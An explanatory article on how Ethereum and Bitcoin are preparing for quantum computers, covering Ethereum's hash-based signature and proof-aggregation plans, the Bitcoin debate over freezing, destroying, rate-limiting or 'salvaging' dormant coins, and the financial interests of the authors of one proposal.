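In November the Ethereum Foundation made protection against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an AI-written news report. The foundation plans to replace elliptic curves with hash-based cryptography in accounts, validators' votes and the storage of data from other networks. Two days later, Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash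 'to rule them all'* that the foundation's researchers had chosen a hash that Ethereum already uses.

Signature size is a bigger problem for Ethereum than for Bitcoin because Ethereum's validators sign constantly. The current system can compress tens of thousands of their signatures into a few dozen, but it depends on elliptic curves. Post-quantum signatures can take up to 6 kilobytes each, according to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses leanPCS for Ethereum Quantum Defense* (2026), so Ethereum needs a new way to combine them.

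The foundation is developing leanVM, which would replace many signatures with one compact proof that they are all valid. Producing these proofs takes powerful computers. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that the draft proposal includes a warning that this work could become concentrated among operators with better hardware. Bitcoin users have the same fear about larger blocks.

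Developers are also testing accounts that use a hash-based signature scheme called leanSPHINCS. Owners can't switch to it yet because no wallet in use supports it, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Quantum-Resistant Account Plan Needs Compatible Wallets* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation expects its research to continue beyond 2027. Even after the main upgrade, operators will have to update many existing smart contracts separately, because Ethereum can't rewrite them automatically.

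### The dispute over dormant coins

New signatures help only owners who still have their keys. If Bitcoin's rules don't change, someone with a quantum computer will eventually be able to take the coins of owners who have lost their keys. Bitcoin's users have mainly discussed three responses, and an informal poll at a 2025 meeting in San Francisco found roughly equal support for each.

Supporters of **leaving the coins alone** see it as a matter of property rights. Bitcoin's promise is that nobody can take or block coins without the owner's key, and an owner who has been silent since 2009 has broken no rule. If a majority can cancel these coins, it could cancel others later. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a great deal of bitcoin, rejects a freeze (Prior, 2026, *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*). A freeze would keep the old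 coins off the market, which could benefit a large holder like him, but it could also damage confidence in the coins he has.

The drawback is that the owners would probably lose their coins anyway. Lopp and colleagues object that this choice rewards whoever gets a quantum computer first, possibly a criminal group or a hostile government. A thief who sold quickly could also push down the price for everyone else.

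The network could destroy the vulnerable coins by refusing to accept any payment from their addresses after a certain date. Thieves would then get nothing, and the old coins would never flood the market. Lopp and colleagues quote Nakamoto's remark that "lost coins only make everyone else's coins worth slightly more". But the blockchain doesn't record whether a key is lost or stored in a safe, so an owner who missed the deadline because they were ill, in prison or unaware of it would also lose their coins.

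Lopp has moved some way towards the critics' position. *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025) warned that people who failed to upgrade would "certainly lose access" to their funds. The April 2026 version would still have ended the old signatures entirely, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin’s quantum migration plan forces the network to choose*. By June, Lopp and colleagues were instead proposing a rescue procedure for owners who upgrade late. Most wallets made since 2012 compute all their keys from one master secret. A quantum computer could find a single key but probably not the master secret, so owners could prove the funds are theirs by showing they know the master secret.

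This makes destruction much less harsh for owners of recent coins, but nobody knows how to do it for pay-to-public-key coins, which the dispute is mainly about.

The Hourglass proposal would limit how fast anyone can spend coins from old addresses. Each block could include only a small number of payments from these addresses, perhaps one. Owners would keep the right to spend, and the coins would reach the market gradually. Lopp and colleagues support the limit for pay-to-public-key coins, but elsewhere in their own proposal they criticise limits of this kind because thieves would still get the coins and would pay miners high fees to go first.

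A limit of one payment per block might also be too loose. Many of the old coins are in batches of 50, the mining reward at the time. If they all were, and each payment released one batch, about 7,200 bitcoin could move each day and all 1.7 million could be gone in eight months. A single fast-clock machine would need at least seven months to break that many keys, so the limit would make little difference to the first such machine, though it would slow down a group of them.

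Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments could treat dormant coins like sunken treasure and license companies to recover them under supervision, which they call "digital salvage". They argue that a law against taking the coins would stop only law-abiding people, leaving the coins to criminals. With licensing, governments could tax the proceeds and keep the money out of hostile states' hands.

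The legal basis is weak, as the paper partly acknowledges. The American model law on unclaimed property applies to a business that holds someone else's assets, such as a bank with a forgotten account, and nobody holds lost bitcoin in that sense. A licence from one country wouldn't bind the others. An owner's silence also doesn't prove they have given up the coins, so a licensed company might be taking them from someone who missed the warnings. For such cases, Babbush and colleagues also propose a separate blockchain where recovered coins could wait while former owners presented other evidence of ownership, but they admit it would be complicated to set up.

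Governments and Bitcoin's users could act independently. Babbush and colleagues think it would be consistent for a government to legalise salvage while advising users to destroy the coins. A government couldn't easily destroy the coins itself, because miners in other countries could still accept payments made with them.

### The authors' financial interests

Some of the paper's authors own cryptocurrencies, including ones that use post-quantum cryptography. They didn't say who owns what, or how much. The authors declared no bets on falling prices, but they reserved the right to make any trades in future. Owners of post-quantum currencies could profit if the paper led investors to leave Bitcoin, while owners of Bitcoin or Ether would lose money if it caused a panic.

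Google could profit from salvage because it builds the kind of machine a salvage business would need, and the dormant coins are worth about $100 billion. Google's paper acknowledges that salvage would create a "powerful, market-based incentive for quantum computer development". This interest is a reason to be cautious about the salvage proposal, though the paper also suggests advising Bitcoin's users to destroy the coins, which would leave a salvage company with nothing to recover.
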